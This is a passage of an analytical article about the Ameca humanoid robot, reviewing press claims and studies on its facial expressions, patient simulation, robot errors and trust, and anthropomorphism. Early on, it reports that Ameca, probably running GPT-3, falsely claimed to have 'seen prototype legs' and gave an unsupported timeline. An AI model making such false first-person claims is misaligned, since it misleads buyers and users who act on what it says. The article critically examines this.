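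The robot's responses were rather conventional, though Science Times (2023) called them shocking. The questioner supplied both the phrase and the premise, and GPT-3 had learned from a vast amount of text in which people worry about the same thing. Ameca was not describing a plan of its own, and it had no special knowledge of the risk. The same answer would probably not have made the news if it had come from a chatbot on a screen.

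The other answer, about working legs within a year, came from a question-and-answer video in November 2022. An engineer asked whether the company planned to give Ameca legs. "I have seen prototype legs," Ameca replied, according to Stuff. It said that Byrun had inspired them and that they were made of aluminium and plastic.

Stuff does not report how the company produced these answers. GPT-3 is the most likely source, since Engineered Arts was demonstrating Ameca with it that year and the rest of the video sounds like a language model's output. For example, Ameca said it would love to have a friend, although in a poem at most a few months earlier it was not looking for any. It also said that if it were about to fall off a cliff, it would rather land in a lake of ketchup than mayonnaise. But an employee could have written the answer about legs, or put the facts about Byrun into the prompt.

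If GPT-3 did produce those words, "I have seen" was false, because GPT-3 accepted only text and could not have received pictures from Ameca's cameras. The legs did exist, and Wade saw them in the workshop that year. The estimate of a year had no such support and turned out to be wrong.

This makes Ameca's story about legs more misleading than its nightmare, although far less frightening. A museum deciding whether to buy a robot might reasonably have taken the story about legs as a product announcement, while nobody could act on the nightmare. Five months later, the company itself was much more cautious. It told IoT World Today that it was developing a mobile version with two legs, but that there were "many hurdles" and it had "not created a full walking humanoid".

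## Does an expressive body help people deal with an AI?

A museum could let visitors talk to a language model through a screen, a microphone and a loudspeaker for far less than the price of an Ameca. Jackson argues that the robot's body helps because people already know how to read faces and gestures. He told Wired that if a robot behaves the way people expect and makes expressions they understand, it can do "a lot of powerful communication".

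Jackson also thinks people will respond emotionally to an expressive robot. In *A New Generation of Robots Seems Increasingly Human*, an article for The New Yorker, Halpern (2023) reports that Jackson asked how it feels when technology in the same room makes eye contact, recognises your expressions and follows your conversation. Jackson said you could call that an art installation, but he saw it as "connecting with people on an emotional level".

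Either of these claims could be true without the other. A face might make a machine's replies easier to follow without anyone feeling close to it, and people might grow fond of a robot even if they constantly misread its expressions.

Jackson compares meeting Ameca to watching a film. People in a cinema don't remark on the red and blue pixels, because they are absorbed in the story. He wants to bring that "willing suspension of disbelief" into the physical world.

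The company's slogan, in the version that designboom and Nordot both quote, goes further: "Human-like artificial intelligence needs a human-like artificial body." "Needs" is too strong, since many people use ChatGPT perfectly well by typing. The slogan makes more sense as a pitch to developers, to whom Engineered Arts offered Ameca as "the digital interface to the real world".

Marshall reported that at the 2023 robotics conference in London, Jackson suggested Ameca could tell stories in care homes or help hotel guests check in. The company was also looking at a chess-playing robot that loses most of its games on purpose, because "the fun is actually just in the participation". Jackson expected these uses to be feasible in two to three years, a period that ended in May 2026. None of the customers the company named in December 2024 was a hotel or a care home.

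The chess partner fits Jackson's argument best. A phone can already beat any human at chess, so the robot can only add company, and its mistakes do no harm. Hotel check-in fits worst, because a guest who arrives at midnight wants a key, and a kiosk can provide one without any conversation. Jackson gives the same reason against robots that wash dishes.

### Seven emotions on a grey face

Jackson's argument depends on people reading the robot's face correctly. Schwarz, Spanknebel and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Automated capture and transfer of human facial expressions to humanoid robots*, a study at the University of Oldenburg. They hope to use Ameca there as a simulated psychiatric patient for training medical staff.

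They showed 40 people, 35 of them nurses, photographs of a human face, a virtual avatar and Ameca. Each face appeared with seven emotions: anger, sadness, disgust, joy, contempt, surprise and fear. The participants saw the 21 pictures in random order, for about 30 seconds each, and picked one of the seven emotions every time. Someone guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time. For four of the emotions, these percentages chose correctly:

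| Emotion | Human | Avatar | Ameca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 87.5 | 57.5 | 65 |
| Fear | 45 | 27.5 | 57.5 |
| Anger | 65 | 40 | 12.5 |
| Disgust | 60 | 10 | 22.5 |

Participants recognised Ameca's anger no better than chance. More people recognised fear on the robot (23) than on the human (18), but there was only one photograph of each, so the difference may be due to the particular pictures.

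In Schwarz and colleagues' figures, Ameca scored about 34 points below the human and 6 below the avatar, averaged over all seven emotions. Yet they write that people recognised the robot's emotions better than the avatar's. The avatar was ahead only because it beat Ameca by 55 points on joy. Without joy, Ameca would be very slightly ahead.

Joy also had the largest drop in recognition from human to robot, 60 percentage points, so at most 40 per cent of people can have recognised it on Ameca. The study tested an automatic method for transferring a person's expression to the robot. It did not test the company's own animations, including the smile it had attempted about ten times.

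The method starts with two photographs of a person, one neutral and one showing the emotion. Software describes each face with 52 numbers, such as how far the left side of the mouth is smiling, and compares the two. It then converts the differences into positions for 13 actuators in Ameca's face, tries them on a simulated Ameca, measures the result and adjusts the positions until the simulated face is within 20 per cent of the target. Engineered Arts counts 27 degrees of freedom in its later face, so the Oldenburg robot may be an older one, or the method may not use all of the face's movements.

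The avatar in the photographs was this simulated Ameca. People recognised joy almost as well on it as on the human, so most of the smile was lost in the transfer from the simulated face to the physical one. That is plausible, because the software corrected its errors on the simulated face and then sent the result to the real one without further correction.

Still photographs are also a hard test for Ameca because its makers put most of their effort into movement. In a second test, the participants watched Ameca perform seven short scenes live, speaking a few sentences in each. The researchers had copied the scenes from actors' performances. This time the participants identified most of the emotions correctly. They did best with fear, sadness and surprise, and worst with joy and disgust.

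Schwarz and colleagues conclude that movement and speech together help people recognise emotions. They probably do, but it is unclear how much the face contributes. When a robot talks about something frightening, its words already largely reveal the emotion, and the researchers report no separate results for the face without the words.

The participants also rated the robot and the avatar on eight qualities, including eerie, creepy, repulsive, likable and trustworthy. Ameca scored better than the avatar on nearly all of them. The paper is inconsistent about friendliness, which it lists once as the exception and once as one of the robot's strengths. The ratings show only that people found Ameca more pleasant than a simulation of it. To show that Ameca avoids the uncanny valley, the study would also have needed to compare it with a human face and a much less humanlike robot.

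### Copying a wrinkled nose

Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia have had more success with the same face. *X2C* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how they began by collecting examples. Ten student volunteers spent 30 hours learning to animate a virtual Ameca, then made 560 short animations. They used a virtual robot because some combinations of settings could permanently damage the real one's skin. From the animations, the researchers took 100,000 pictures of the face, each paired with the 30 control values that produced it. The pictures include lopsided expressions, which earlier collections for other robots had left out.

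A neural network trained on these pairs can take a picture of Ameca's face and output the settings that produced it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this in *VividFace* to make the robot copy a person live. A phone films the person, one network redraws the expression on an image of the virtual robot, and a second network turns that image into control values for the real robot.

The system initially lost details such as nose wrinkles because its first network had learned mainly from human faces. Further training on pictures of the robot restored them. This could matter a lot for disgust, which people show partly by wrinkling the nose and which few of the Oldenburg participants recognised on Ameca.

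The system is also fast, taking 0.034 seconds on average, and less than 0.05 seconds for 99 per cent of expressions when the computer had nothing else to do. These times were measured only until the software sent its command, so they exclude the time the motors take to move the skin.

Five people rated how realistically the robot imitated a human, on a scale from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues' system scored 4.76, compared with 3.53 for their previous version and 2.23 or less for two methods from other researchers. Five raters are very few, and they had an easier task than the participants in Oldenburg. They saw the human's expression next to the robot's and judged the likeness, but didn't have to say which emotion the robot was meant to show. The robot could therefore score well by accurately copying an ambiguous expression.

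Ameca's face can probably do better than the Oldenburg photographs suggest, but confirming this would take a naming test with the better method. The test should use the physical robot, because the virtual and real faces may not show the same expression at the same settings. Li and colleagues assume they do, but the missing smile in Oldenburg gives some reason to doubt it.

Both methods also need a human to copy. When a language model is talking, there is no one to copy, so the software has to determine how the face moves.

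### A patient on a screen

*Comparing Patient Simulation With a Humanoid Robot or a Human Actor*, an earlier pilot study from Oldenburg by Schwarz, Hellmers and colleagues (2025), used Ameca to simulate a patient with schizophrenia. Of the 21 medical students and nurses asked to diagnose the patient, 11 watched Ameca and 10 watched a video of a human actor presenting the same symptoms.

The two groups did about equally well. Ten of the eleven people who watched Ameca got the diagnosis right, as did nine of the ten who watched the actor. The actor was more convincing, though. Eight of the ten called the video "very realistic", while only three of the eleven said so of the robot.

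This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train nurses with Ameca, because a robot can repeat the same symptoms all day. But it gives less support to Jackson's argument, because a video on an ordinary screen worked just as well. The symptoms were also conveyed largely in words. For example, a patient who believes that someone is putting thoughts into his head has to describe that belief, which doesn't require a very expressive face.

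The most useful experiment would give people the same language model through Ameca, on a screen and as a voice alone. Kushina and colleagues did part of this by having 19 people make small talk with Ameca, which was running a language model, for three minutes at each of four distances. Average comfort was 8.3 out of 10 at two metres and 7.6 at half a metre, which are good scores for a 1.87-metre robot at close range. The researchers always started at the farthest distance and moved closer, so tiredness could explain some of the small drop. They had no screen or voice for comparison, so it remains unknown whether people would have been just as comfortable with a phone.

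### When Pepper interrupts

Jackson's claim depends on the robot behaving as people expect. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a robot doesn't in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, using Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the experiment in detail.

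Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh" while it listened. The other half met a Pepper that had the same lines but stayed motionless. A hidden operator controlled both versions from a script.

Each man chatted with Pepper and then made some decisions with it. In one task, he imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items. Pepper then argued for a different one, and the researchers counted how often he changed his mind. The first two rounds went smoothly, but in the third Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons and asked him to repeat himself.

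These errors cut the robot's influence by more than half, and the men's reported trust fell sharply with both versions. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, the researchers' own article about the study (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), reports that errors did this damage whether or not the robot was expressive. Expressiveness did change how people's brains handled the errors. With the expressive robot, activity rose in regions that people use to reason about other minds. Oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, rose when the robot made errors, and the men with the most of it trusted the expressive robot least. The researchers interpret this as the men becoming wary, as if a person had been rude to them.

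It is less clear whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* says that trust in it fell faster and more dramatically. Drexel University says more cautiously that trust fell for both robots, but that the loss affected people's behavior only with the expressive one. Either way, Pepper's charm did not prevent people from losing trust in it. The errors always came last in a long session, which could explain some of the decline, but a further check that varied the order gave a little support for the same pattern.

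These results may not apply directly to Ameca. Pepper's face is rigid plastic, so the study tested nods, gestures and eye contact, but not smiles or frowns. The participants were all men, and the robot's mistakes were scripted and all came in one round. A more humanlike face might raise people's expectations and make an error seem worse, but it might also help the robot recover if it could look convincingly sorry.

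The mistakes are very relevant to Ameca, however. In November 2022 Jackson called Ameca "the worst-ever party guest" because it butted in on every conversation and never shut up, according to The Economist's *Humanoid robots are getting close to reality*. The company was then training its robots to recognise who was paying attention or making eye contact. Pepper lost influence partly because it interrupted people, so interrupting less would probably do more for trust in Ameca than adding a few motors to its cheeks.

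### The museum in Mountain View

Ameca is at the centre of "Chatbots Decoded: Exploring AI", an exhibition at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. Kirsten Tashev, who runs the museum's exhibitions, calls the robot a "nearly mind-blowing experience" for visitors. She says it delights people of all ages, including younger visitors, who are notoriously hard to engage, and she praises its ability to "read the room".

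This testimony comes from a customer, in the press release announcing Engineered Arts' 2024 funding. The museum had built an exhibition around the robot, so it had good reason to speak well of Ameca. Tashev gives no figures for how many people visit or how long they stay. But a curator knows which exhibits children ignore, so her remark about younger visitors is some evidence that the robot gets people's attention.

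It isn't evidence that they learn more about chatbots. The museum could test this by putting the same model on a screen in the next room and asking visitors afterwards how it works.

### Crediting the robot with a mind

Ameca's cameras can find faces and its software can turn the head towards whoever is speaking, but "read the room" implies that the robot understands what people there think and feel. If a museum professional describes Ameca this way, visitors may well do the same.

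Matthias Scheutz, a professor at Tufts University who studies how people deal with robots, makes this objection in Halpern's article. He says a robot's resemblance to humans can lead people to assume it has more abilities than it does, and then to become frustrated and resentful when it falls short. Scheutz has a commercial interest in plainer machines, because he also runs a company whose software works on a robot that looks like a tablet on a wheeled stand. But *Robots with Display Screens*, an independent experiment at the University of Auckland, supports his view. In it, 30 people had their blood pressure taken with the help of a wheeled robot that had a face on a screen. A more humanlike face made them think the robot had a better personality, but it also led them to overrate the robot by crediting it with more mind.

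Jackson's answer, given after Ameca's glance in Geneva, is that language models have no emotions or intentions. The objection, though, is about what people believe about the machine. Jackson partly agrees with his critics about that, since he told Taylor it was easy to imagine that the robot functions like a human.

His comparison with cinema is a better answer. Filmgoers know they are watching actors, just as museum visitors know the grey figure with the open neck is a machine. They play along because they enjoy it. David Hanson, who makes the humanoid robot Sophia, similarly sees it as no different from a character in a book, according to Halpern.

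This works up to a point, but people can know that something is a machine and still overestimate how much it understands. Probably nobody in Auckland mistook a wheeled robot with a screen for a person. A film also doesn't answer questions or give advice, so cinema audiences have little reason to act on what they half believe.

People credit plain chatbots with minds too, so removing the body would not solve the problem. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,000 exchanges between people and language models. The models seemed more humanlike when people found them warm and good at understanding what others think. Competence did not significantly affect how humanlike they seemed, but both competence and warmth affected trust.

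Ameca's face conveys warmth well, which could mislead people. The software picks an expression to suit the tone of a reply without checking whether the reply is true, so Ameca can smile as warmly over a wrong answer as over a right one. A hotel guest who is told the wrong time for breakfast will soon find out. The care home is more worrying, because a resident with dementia may believe the friendly storyteller is real and may ask it whether it is time to take her tablets.
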